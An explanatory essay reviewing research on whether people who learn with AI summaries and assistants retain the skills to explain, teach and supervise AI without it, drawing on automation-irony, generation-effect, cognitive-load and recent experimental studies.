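# Whether Learning with AI Leaves People Able to Teach and Supervise Without It

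## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write summaries, answer questions and produce computer code. Students study with them, and professionals use them for work that they would once have had to learn to do themselves. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have begun to measure what these people know without the assistant. The question matters beyond schools because lawmakers and companies rely on people to supervise AI, which means checking whether its work is right and correcting it or taking over when it is not. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

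A developer might ask an AI assistant to write a program that collects records from several websites at once, using a programming library she has never used. She pastes in the code it returns, and the program runs. Three weeks later, the program starts to lose records now and then, with no error message, and two repairs the assistant proposes don't work. She now has to find the fault herself, in code she did not write and a library she did not study. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial that gives some reason to doubt that she can. Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic tested 52 software engineers, and those who had used an assistant did particularly badly on quiz questions about diagnosing errors.

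### Four abilities

With the assistant, the developer did her task well, since her employer wanted a working program and got one. Writing a similar program alone, explaining the code to a new colleague, and noticing a bug in the assistant's next version are separate abilities. Performance with the tool is by far the easiest to measure, because it is the work that the person hands in. It is also the least informative about the person's own ability, because nobody can tell from the work which parts the person contributed.

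Psychologists had a version of this distinction, between performance and learning, long before ChatGPT. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, describe performance as what a person does during a task, with whatever support is available, and learning as a lasting change in what the person can later recall and apply independently. A student who crams the night before an exam may perform well but remember little of the material later.

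*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 learners. In studies that let the AI group keep using AI during the final exam, that group led by 0.76 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread), which is a large difference. In studies that took the AI away, the difference was close to zero, at -0.06. Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the exam, and six of the ten were not true experiments, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a lead that appears only when students can use AI is hard to count as learning.

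Other pooled figures mix the two kinds of exam. Yan and colleagues criticise a meta-analysis in which Deng and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT improves "student learning" and reported a gain of 0.7 in academic performance. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), nine of the 51 studies behind that estimate let students use ChatGPT in the assessment itself, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether students could use it.

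The ability to explain is harder to test than the ability to answer. Explaining takes conceptual understanding, which means knowing why something works well enough to explain it, apply it to a new case and see when it is wrong. A person can pass a multiple-choice test on remembered facts with little of this understanding. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident, a doctor still in training, whose AI-written clinical note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to give the reasoning behind it when asked directly. This is an anecdote, but anyone reading only the note would have graded the resident highly.

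To catch the tool's errors, a person needs some idea of what a right answer looks like and a reason to look for mistakes. People often lack that reason, since they tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI detected fewer of its errors and felt no less confident.

This last point means that we can't answer the question just by asking people how much they have learned. In one study that Tsim and colleagues cite, 95 to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. Self-ratings can also miss a real gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students who were allowed to use AI to study a new topic scored higher on a test afterwards than the other students, but rated their knowledge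 no higher.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about supervisors who lack practice is older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what the human operator still has to do after engineers have automated a system. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the machine may have become inexperienced again. The operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong, so someone whose skill has faded must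 handle a situation that requires more skill than average.

Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and in her view an operator's knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when the operator uses it and sees the results. Operators who are taught the theory in a classroom, without suitable exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it.

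Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The watcher must also know what correct behaviour would be, which takes special training or special displays. And if engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, the watcher has no clear grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called the watcher's task impossible. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

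Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. They quote research on developers who have become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Their paper is a position paper, and the argument doesn't fit software development as well as it fits Bainbridge's plants, because a developer with a bug usually has hours or days, while a plant operator may have seconds. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

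Not every tool wears away the skill it replaces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper suggests that generative AI might have a different effect because a calculator takes over the arithmetic, while a language model can take over composing the thought, but it treats this as a hypothesis. Bainbridge's argument is also best read as a hypothesis. It gives a mechanism, and whether that mechanism operates in a given job has to be measured.

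### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge noticed that the operators of her day had mostly run their plants by hand before automation arrived. The automated systems were "riding on their skills", she wrote, and nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills.

Medical educators now call the two halves of that remark deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced both terms along with mis-skilling, which means picking up faulty habits from an AI's mistakes. Lenharo reports a case of deskilling that did not involve AI. When accountants lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade, it turned out that they had forgotten how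 to do several routine tasks.

Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. To show deskilling, one needs a record of what the same people could do earlier. Such a record doesn't help with never-skilling, because a trainee who uses AI will probably still improve. If her score rises from 30 to 50 over a year, the loss is visible only when she is compared with similar trainees who worked without AI and reached 60.

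The risk of losing skills and the risk of never learning them do not divide neatly between experienced and young people. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an AI agent to write in a new programming language. She could lose skills she has built over twenty years, and she could also fail to learn the new language.

### What an unaided test can show

An unaided test is one that people take without AI or other help, whether or not they used AI while learning or working beforehand. Any claim about what a person has retained requires at least this kind of test. How much the test proves depends on which people are compared.

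A before-and-after comparison is the weaker design because it cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effects of whatever else changed at the same time. Lenharo describes experienced doctors in Poland who got an AI system that flags precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of cases before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The drop may reflect deskilling, but Margondai and colleagues relay the objection that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection rates.

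A randomized experiment deals with this by deciding at random who gets the AI. The groups are then alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so a difference on the later test that is too large to be luck must come from the assignment. Contractor and Reyes ran such an experiment with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only students in half the rooms could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

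Even this clean design measures only the effect of being allowed to use AI, and about 70% of the students who were allowed to use it did. Among those who did, some asked for explanations and others had the essay written for them. They were not randomly assigned to these uses, so differences in their results may reflect differences between the students that already existed. The test also has to be taken without help, but more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the estimated gain by a little or by almost half, depending on how they are identified.

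### How to read an effect size

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

On Contractor and Reyes's first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher. Scores in the group without AI had a standard deviation (SD) of about 26 points, so the effect was 0.28 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61% of it. The test had five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

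The choice of unit can change how large an effect appears. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, a little over half of what it had been, but in SDs it had fallen only from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the second test were less spread out. Percentages can mislead even more. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 17% worse than the control group on an unaided exam. That figure is correct, but it sounds more alarming than the equivalent -0.19 SD, which Contractor and Reyes report, or about five points out of a hundred.

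### Compared with what?

An effect size is always a difference from something. Fischer and colleagues, whose experiment Contractor and Reyes summarise, gave some students in Berlin an AI tutor along with two economics textbook excerpts and others the excerpts alone, and the tutor raised unaided exam scores by 0.34 SD. In another experiment from the same review, medical interns had either ChatGPT-assisted instruction or ordinary bedside teaching, and their exam scores were practically equal. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI works for economics and fails for medicine. One control group had a book and the other had a teacher. (Both groups of interns also scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference.)

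Web search is a third possible comparison, and often the realistic one, because most people would use it if they had no AI. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google and found somewhat worse results for ChatGPT, but the study was small and the difference could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also let their control group search and read online, so the gain they found is over ordinary study with the web.

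Results also depend on how long people study. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and both used nearly all of it. In many other experiments, people stop when they feel they have finished, and the AI group may finish sooner. If that group then does worse on the test, the AI may have taught them less per minute, or they may have studied for fewer minutes. Contractor and Reyes measured a gain among students who used the time they saved to keep studying the subject, and students who stop once the essay is done may not gain as much.

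## Why might putting sources together yourself teach more than reading a summary?

One person might spend half an hour synthesizing several sources, or combining them into one connected account, while another spends the same time reading an AI's synthesis of them. Two psychological theories, both decades older than AI summaries, make conflicting predictions about who would learn more. According to generative learning theory, people understand and remember best what they have produced themselves. According to cognitive load theory, beginners have so little mental capacity to spare that they learn most when someone explains the subject clearly.

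### Two articles about carbon capture

Suppose a student wants to know why it is expensive to capture carbon dioxide from the waste gas of a power plant. She finds two short articles. An engineer writes that the main cost is energy. The plant passes its waste gas through a liquid that binds the carbon dioxide, and then needs a lot of steam to heat the liquid until it releases the gas again. Energy costs $40 for each tonne captured, and equipment costs $30. An economist, writing about another plant with the same equipment, says that the main cost is the equipment, at $150 a tonne, while energy costs $40. (The figures are made up.)

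The student first has to select what matters. She can leave aside the engineer's description of the liquid's chemistry and the economist's history of subsidies. Comparing the figures, she sees that energy costs the same in both articles, so they disagree only about equipment. She then has to find out why the same equipment would cost five times as much per tonne in the economist's article. She goes back and notices that the engineer's plant runs nearly all year and captures a million tonnes, while the economist's runs only when demand for electricity is high and captures 200,000. The equipment costs $30 million a year either way. Finally, she connects this with something she already knows, perhaps that a car costs more per trip if it spends most of the week in the garage.

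An AI could have given her the result in a short paragraph. Carbon capture costs money for energy and equipment. Energy is the larger cost at plants that run all year, but equipment is the larger cost at plants that run only part of the time, because the same equipment captures fewer tonnes.

This is a good summary, and the student no longer has to select, compare or resolve anything. She can still connect it with what she knows, but she can follow it without doing so. She also doesn't find out that the two authors disagreed, or that either article alone would have misled her.

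Suppose a factory next door offers each plant enough free heat to cover all the energy it needs for capture. The engineer's plant would save $40 out of $70 a tonne, and the economist's $40 out of $190. A student who has reconciled the articles has already done most of this reasoning, while one who read the paragraph can probably see which plant gains more but has to start the reasoning now.

The comparison holds only if the first student succeeded. She might never have noticed how many hours each plant runs. She might have decided that one author was wrong, or believed whichever article she read last. In that case the summary would have taught her more.

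### Producing an answer and recalling it

The simplest evidence for generative learning theory comes from experiments with word pairs. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students 100 pairs each. Half the students read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to come up with the synonym. Earlier experiments had sometimes let people choose their own words, which might have been easier to remember. Here the clue left hardly any choice, so both groups had the same words. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them afterwards. In a later experiment with rhymes, producing a word helped people recognise that word but not the clue they had used to produce it.

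This advantage of producing over reading is called the generation effect. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, estimated it at 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments and found that people remembered about 58% of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. The gap was 14 percentage points when the same people produced some items and read others, but 7 points when each person did only one. Part of the larger gap may arise because people who do both neglect the items they only have to read. Someone who gets all her summaries from an AI is more like the people who only read, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide.

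Effort alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. McCurdy and colleagues found that difficult generation tasks helped no more than easy ones, and that producing meaningless strings of letters didn't help.

Learning word pairs is very different from learning about carbon capture from articles. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) reviewed experiments with longer texts, in which some people filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order while others read the intact text. The average gain was 0.41 SD, or 0.28 SD after a correction for small studies with weak results that may have gone unpublished. With informative texts, ordering sentences helped much more (0.77 SD) than filling in letters (0.23 SD). This is encouraging for synthesis, which also requires people to work out how ideas relate to each other.

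In the same meta-analysis, the gain was close to zero (0.05 SD) for texts of more than 900 words. On questions that went beyond what the text stated, it was 0.21 SD and could have been due to chance. These estimates rest on only twelve and six results, respectively, and the effect of length disappeared once Schindler and Richter accounted for other differences between the studies. Still, people who ask an AI for a synthesis usually have more than 900 words to read, and questions that go beyond the text are the ones that test understanding. The evidence for the generation effect is therefore weakest for the texts and questions most relevant to synthesis.

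Recalling something also helps people remember it, even if they get no feedback. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 students learn a short passage about the sun or about sea otters. Some studied it in four sessions. Others studied it in one session and then tried three times to write down what they remembered, without seeing it again. Five minutes later, the students who had only read the passage recalled 83% of it, and those who had practised recalling it remembered 71%. A week later, the students who had only read it recalled 40% and the others 61%, even though the first group had read it about 14 times and the second about 3 times.

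Psychologists call this retrieval practice, and its benefits are well supported. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies in which testing beat restudying by 0.50 SD, and another in which testing produced a 0.40 SD gain in people's ability to use what they had learned in other ways.

Retrieval practice is a limited argument against AI summaries, because students can also practise retrieval by reading a summary, closing it and writing down what they remember. They may recall very little while reconciling two articles with both open. The experiments are evidence against reading a summary without then trying to recall it.

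### Explaining to oneself and to others

Self-explanation means working out, usually sentence by sentence, what a text means and why it is true. In an experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994), 14 eighth-graders explained each line of a passage about blood circulation to themselves, while 10 others read the passage twice. The explainers learned more. The study was tiny, but a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations.

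*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) fits such findings into a ranking of four ways to learn. A student is passive when she reads silently, active when she underlines sentences, and constructive when she produces something that goes beyond the material, such as an explanation, notes in her own words or an account that integrates several texts. Learning is interactive when she does this in a dialogue. Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more with each step from passive to interactive.

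They say passive readers learn less because a reader can store new information without connecting it to what she already believes. They describe a student who had read about blood clotting and correctly explained that platelets form a scab over a cut. But when an interviewer asked for her own theory of how a cut heals, her answer was still wrong. She said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it.

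By this ranking, integrating the two carbon capture articles is constructive, and reading the AI's paragraph is passive. But the ranking applies to what the learner does with the material. A student who stops after each sentence of the summary to ask herself why it is true is being constructive. If she is asked to write a summary herself, she may just copy some sentences from the source and delete the rest, which Chi and Wylie count as only active.

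Chi and Wylie also allow a computer to be a partner in a dialogue if its replies are relevant, but both partners must contribute new ideas. When one partner does most of the explaining and the other only agrees, Chi and Wylie expect the explainer to learn more. In a conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot often does most of the explaining.

*Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework* (2023) disputes the ranking's assumption that a student's behaviour shows how engaged she is. Chi and Wylie themselves concede that a student who sits still and listens may be thinking hard. This limits research on AI summaries, because a log of clicks and prompts shows even less of what a reader is thinking than classroom behaviour does.

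Explaining material to someone else seems to work similarly. Carpenter and Sanchez (2025), in *A closer look at students' knowledge of effective learning strategies*, cite experiments in which students who explained the material learned more than students who either spent extra time studying it or only prepared to explain it. In some of this research, by Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer, students who studied a lesson in order to teach it did better on an immediate test than students who studied it for a test. A week later, the students who had actually taught the lesson were the ones who still benefited. Expecting to teach may therefore make people read more carefully, whether they read articles or an AI summary, but most of the lasting gain seems to come from explaining the material.

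### Why a clear summary feels like enough

Producing, recalling and explaining work well, but students often think they learn more by reading. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who only read the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, but they remembered the least. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, and people take the ease as a sign that they know the material.

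People are especially bad at judging whether they can explain something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how one of them works. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and suggested that people confuse what they can work out while looking at a device with what they know without it. A reader with a summary on the screen could easily make the same mistake.

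The illusion can also turn students against better teaching. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics material at Harvard. Some students listened to a polished lecture, while others worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. They swapped methods for the next topic. Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group work, but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

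People who find sources themselves can still become overconfident. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who had looked up answers with a search engine overestimated what they knew.

Telling students about this may not help much. Carpenter and Sanchez surveyed 185 undergraduates, and 45 rated explaining as a highly effective way to learn. When asked why they might still not do it, 47% of those 45 said it made them anxious or stressed, 33% said it took too much time, and 29% said it took too much effort. Students can avoid the stress, time and effort of explaining by reading an AI summary instead.

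### The case for a clear explanation

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. Material is therefore harder to learn when more pieces have to be considered together. Someone can learn ten foreign words one at a time, but to understand the carbon capture articles, a reader has to consider the energy costs, the equipment costs, the tonnes captured and the running hours together. A beginner may be unable to hold all four in mind, while someone with a background in economics sees them as one familiar idea, a fixed cost divided among fewer units.

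A beginner who has to search for the answer spends much of her mental capacity on the search, and she may find the answer without learning why it is right. If she gets a clear explanation, she can use that capacity to understand it.

The best evidence for this comes from worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) had some algebra students study worked examples while others solved more of the equations themselves. Those who studied the examples later solved similar equations faster and with fewer errors, but had no advantage on equations with a different structure. In a meta-analysis of 55 studies in mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues (2023) found that worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations. This is about as large as the effects of retrieval practice and self-explanation.

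The advantage depends on what the learner already knows. Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) combined 60 experiments in which learners got either more or less help. Beginners did better with more help, by about 0.5 SD, while learners with good prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4 SD. Cognitive load theorists call this the expertise reversal effect. In their view, someone who already knows how to solve a problem wastes mental capacity reading an explanation she doesn't need and reconciling it with her own method.

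Learning from the web is likely to strain a beginner more than learning from a textbook. Von Hoyer and colleagues point out that most web pages were not designed for teaching and that search engines do not rank them by how much people learn from them. The learner has to judge and integrate these pages while also navigating them, and both tasks use the same limited mental capacity. A good AI summary removes much of this strain.

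It is less clear how far the worked-example results carry over to AI summaries. A worked example shows every step, while many summaries give only the conclusion. The paragraph on carbon capture falls in between because it gives the reason but leaves out the figures. The comparison groups in worked-example experiments also had to solve problems with little help, so the results don't show that a finished explanation beats practice with good hints. In reply to researchers who favour direct instruction, Chi and Wylie argue that a good tutor's help often consists of prompts that get the student to produce the next step, for example by starting a sentence about blood flow and letting her finish it. If so, guidance works partly because it makes students produce the steps themselves.

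The two camps also disagree about whether difficulty helps when the material is complex. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues from cognitive load theory and cites the 2007 meta-analysis, in which the generation effect was larger for simple tasks. McCurdy and colleagues found no such difference in experiments that deliberately varied the difficulty. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* concludes that retrieval practice does help with complex material, including physiology, despite some early results to the contrary. Cognitive load theory therefore makes a better case against leaving beginners alone with hard sources than against testing them on what they have read.

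### What the theories predict about AI summaries

If the student with the two articles is new to the subject, cognitive load theory predicts that she will learn more from the AI's paragraph, while generative learning theory predicts that she will learn more from the articles, as long as she manages to reconcile them. If she reaches the wrong conclusion, she may remember it better because she produced it herself. If she already knows the economics of power plants, both theories predict that she will learn more by putting the articles together herself. An experiment that mixes beginners and experts could therefore find no average difference even if the summary helped one group and harmed the other.

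The timing of the test should also matter. If reading a summary is like rereading a passage, people who read summaries may at first do as well as those who put the sources together themselves, or better, but fall behind within a week. Cognitive load theory gives no particular reason to expect this, because it suggests that a beginner who has understood a clear explanation should remember it at least as well as one who struggled to reach the same understanding.

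Generative learning theory predicts that people who read summaries will have the most trouble when they have to explain the subject or apply it to a new case, such as the offer of free heat. Melumad and Yun tested something close to this by having people learn from an AI summary or from web links and then write advice for others. Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners will do better on such tasks after reading a summary, if it includes the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

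The theories recommend different summaries. A cognitive load theorist would help a beginner by having the AI include the tonnes captured at each plant and show the cost divided by the tonnes. A generative learning theorist would have the AI leave out the division and ask the student why the same equipment costs five times as much per tonne at one plant as at the other.

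## Can people who learned from AI summaries advise or teach others?

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Participants learned about a topic from a language model's summary or from web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else. In line with generative learning theory, Melumad and Yun expected the summary readers to know the topic less deeply and to give sparser, less original and less persuasive advice. The results supported this, but it is harder to tell whether the summary readers knew less or just tried less hard.

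### Advice for a friend with a garden

In the first experiment, 1,104 paid online participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group learned about the subject with Google Search and the other with ChatGPT. Then everyone wrote the friend advice.

Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes how, across the main experiments, people who had learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing their advice, and felt that it was less their own. People who had used web links wrote longer texts with more original content, and their texts differed more from one another.

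The summary readers felt they had learned less, which is a little surprising because easy reading tends to make people overconfident. Perhaps people also judge their learning by how long they spent on it, and these readers knew they had stopped early. The advice they gave is better evidence of how much they learned than these self-ratings.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The 10,462 participants are a reason to believe that the pattern is real, but not that the differences are large, because a large sample makes even small differences statistically significant. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough, which would put the average web searcher ahead of only about 55% of the summary readers. The real gaps may be much larger.

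### The same facts in two formats

Google and ChatGPT show people different information, so the ChatGPT group may have had less to pass on. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed this difference by giving everyone the same information. Each participant typed a single query about the garden and got results that the researchers had fixed in advance, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still wrote weaker advice.

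This is the most informative of the experiments because the facts can't explain the difference, so the cause must be the format or how people respond to it. But the control limited the summary group to one query, so nobody in that group could ask follow-up questions, which are the main thing a chatbot offers that a printed summary doesn't. Although the experiment is a good test of reading a synthesis, it is therefore a poor test of having a conversation.

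How much people's advice varies is also an ambiguous measure of what they learned. People who get a list of links choose which to open, and in what order, so two of them may remember different tips even though both could have read the same ones. Their advice will then differ more than the advice of two people who read the same summary. If everyone uses the summary, that variety is lost, but this doesn't mean that any one summary reader knows less than any one searcher.

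In a third experiment, both groups used Google. One used ordinary search results and the other used AI Overview, the summary Google now places above its links, and both gave advice on leading a healthier life. The pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on people's opinions of ChatGPT or their habits with chatbots.

In another experiment, the language model supplied web links along with its summary, but participants still reported shallower knowledge than those who used a standard search. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who had received a summary had little motivation to go on to the original sources. Many AI products now add links to their answers. These links are useful for checking a claim, but this evidence suggests that few people will study from them unless something else makes them.

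### What the readers thought

Melumad and Yun tested whether AI learners, who felt less knowledgeable, also gave less useful advice. The 1,501 people who evaluated the advice didn't know how its writers had learned. They found the AI learners' advice less informative and less persuasive, and were less likely to follow it.

*Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, from Wharton, where Melumad teaches, reports that evaluators preferred the searchers' advice even when the underlying facts were identical. But according to Hedrih, the evaluators in the fourth experiment read the advice from the AI Overview study. In that study, both groups used the same company's search page but did not necessarily see the same facts. The evaluators may have preferred the searchers' advice partly because it included information that the AI group never saw.

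The searchers also wrote more, and this may have affected the ratings, since longer text with more details tends to look more informative. The evaluators judged only whether the advice seemed good. Testing whether it was good would require checking it against what dietitians recommend, or measuring what readers could remember and do afterwards. Originality isn't a reliable measure of quality either, since unusual gardening advice is sometimes wrong and standard tips are often standard because they work.

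### Less time, or less learned per minute?

The AI groups spent less time learning, and this could be the whole explanation. If people who get a summary stop early whenever nobody prevents them, they will know less, whatever the reason. But the reason matters a great deal to a teacher deciding how students should spend an hour of class. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, where both groups studied for about equally long, access to AI raised test scores. Their students also had the web, and they answered test questions instead of writing advice, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that much of the loss in Melumad and Yun's experiments might disappear if the AI learners studied for longer. An experiment with identical facts, a fixed study time and the same advice task would test this.

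The participants also had little reason to keep going. Hedrih points out that they were paid the same however good their advice was, and that the friend they were advising was imaginary. Low stakes probably affect summary readers more, because they can start writing at once, while someone with a list of links has to open and compare a few first. A person who has to give a talk on the subject tomorrow might read the summary, notice what she couldn't answer, and ask about it. However, Hedrih reports that the results held in later experiments on topics that were highly relevant to the participants personally. Still, caring about a topic motivates people less than having to answer for their advice.

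Teaching requires more understanding than giving written advice, because a teacher has to answer questions. Suppose a learner reads in a summary that vegetables should be watered in the morning and tells a friend, who leaves for work at six and asks whether the evening would do. If the learner knows that morning watering loses less to evaporation and gives the leaves time to dry, which discourages fungal disease, she can say that the evening is fine if the friend waters the soil and keeps the leaves dry. If she knows only the tip, she can only repeat it. She can write a note to a friend without answering such questions, but pupils in a class ask them often. A teacher must also recognise what a pupil has misunderstood, which a list of tips doesn't cover.

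The experiments are good evidence that people who stop after reading an AI summary will pass on less than people who search. They are weaker evidence about conceptual understanding, because someone can write good gardening advice with very little of it.

Melumad does not object to using a language model for a quick factual answer, but she advises against relying on its summaries alone to gain deep knowledge of a field.

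### When the writer has to give reasons

A smaller experiment came closer to testing explanation by asking students to justify a recommendation. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google before making their recommendation. Those who used ChatGPT found the work less mentally demanding, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker.

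This matches Melumad and Yun's findings on quality but not on variety, since the ChatGPT group's recommendations were no more alike than the Google group's. With 91 students, a modest difference in variety could easily have gone unnoticed. The students also used GPT-3.5, a 2022 model far weaker than the ones they would use now. A better model would probably have given them better arguments to repeat, but they might not have understood those arguments any better.

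Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, found no such loss. Twenty students wrote an essay on how the internet or the power grid works, spent up to ten minutes learning about it with ChatGPT or Google, and then wrote the essay again. They repeated this with the other topic and tool. Two outside experts graded the essays, and the tool made no broad difference to the grades.

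Explaining how a power grid works is a fairer test of understanding than giving garden tips, and because each student used both tools, differences in talent cancel out. But with 20 students, only a large effect would have stood out from chance. The students could also look at their notes while writing the second essay. Divekar and colleagues reasonably allowed this so that students would focus on understanding rather than memorizing jargon, but a student who had saved a good explanation from ChatGPT could refer to it during the essay, whereas she would not have it when a pupil asked her a question.

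In Divekar and colleagues' study, students' messages to ChatGPT were richer than their search queries, and more often showed that they knew what they didn't understand and what would help. The researchers conclude that students' effort shifted from finding and combining sources with Google to identifying gaps in their knowledge and asking about them with ChatGPT. Identifying and asking about gaps is useful to a future teacher, but Melumad and Yun's one-query experiment gave participants no chance to do it.

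After a conversation with a model, people also carry some of its language into their advice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with their model's messages than with a matched set of other messages. The longest shared run averaged only about one and a half content words, so they weren't copying. The advice concentrated on a narrower range of ideas than before, most clearly after conversations with ChatGPT. But it was no shorter, and people who had used the same company's model did not write more alike.

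The last two results differ from Melumad and Yun's, most likely because each participant had a separate conversation about a dilemma with no standard answer, instead of reading one summary of well-known facts. When advisers reuse the model's words, the people they advise are partly getting the model's advice. If the model is wrong and the adviser can't tell, the mistake reaches someone who never used the AI.

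### Remembering one's own essay

In the best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write short essays in three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and after each session an interviewer asked them to quote from the essay they had just finished.

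After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group had trouble quoting a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is a very large difference even for such a small sample, but it is less clear what it measures. By the third session, many in the ChatGPT group were mostly pasting in the model's text, and few people can quote text they pasted. Quoting an essay also isn't the same as understanding it, since people may still be able to explain an argument they can't quote, and can recite words they don't understand. Still, people who don't remember what their essay says would have trouble defending it.

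Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT group and the unaided group swapped conditions. People who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, on a topic they had written about before. Their brain regions coordinated less strongly than the unaided group's had at their peak. Kosmyna and colleagues call the downside of earlier AI use "cognitive debt".

The comparison supports a milder reading, that the former ChatGPT users' results reflect missed practice rather than damage. In this session they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the other group had reached its peak after one or two rounds of practice. According to Kosmyna and colleagues' summary, the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity was higher than the unaided group's in its first session but lower than that group's later level. If AI use had damaged anything, one would expect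 the former ChatGPT users to start lower than people who were new to the task.

Both the human teachers and an AI judge gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone in the fourth session, although the abstract states that the ChatGPT group did worse in scoring, brain activity and language. Those essays reused phrases from the earlier AI-assisted ones, so the writers had evidently remembered some of the model's wording.

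In a published comment on the study, Miloš Stanković and colleagues objected to the small sample and to parts of the brain-wave analysis, found inconsistencies in how the results were reported, and recommended more cautious conclusions. The fourth-session results deserve the most caution because each group had only nine people. The firmer finding is that people who had the AI write for them had trouble quoting their essays. People who wrote unaided first and got ChatGPT only in the fourth session remembered their essays well.

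### Giving feedback after the prompts stop

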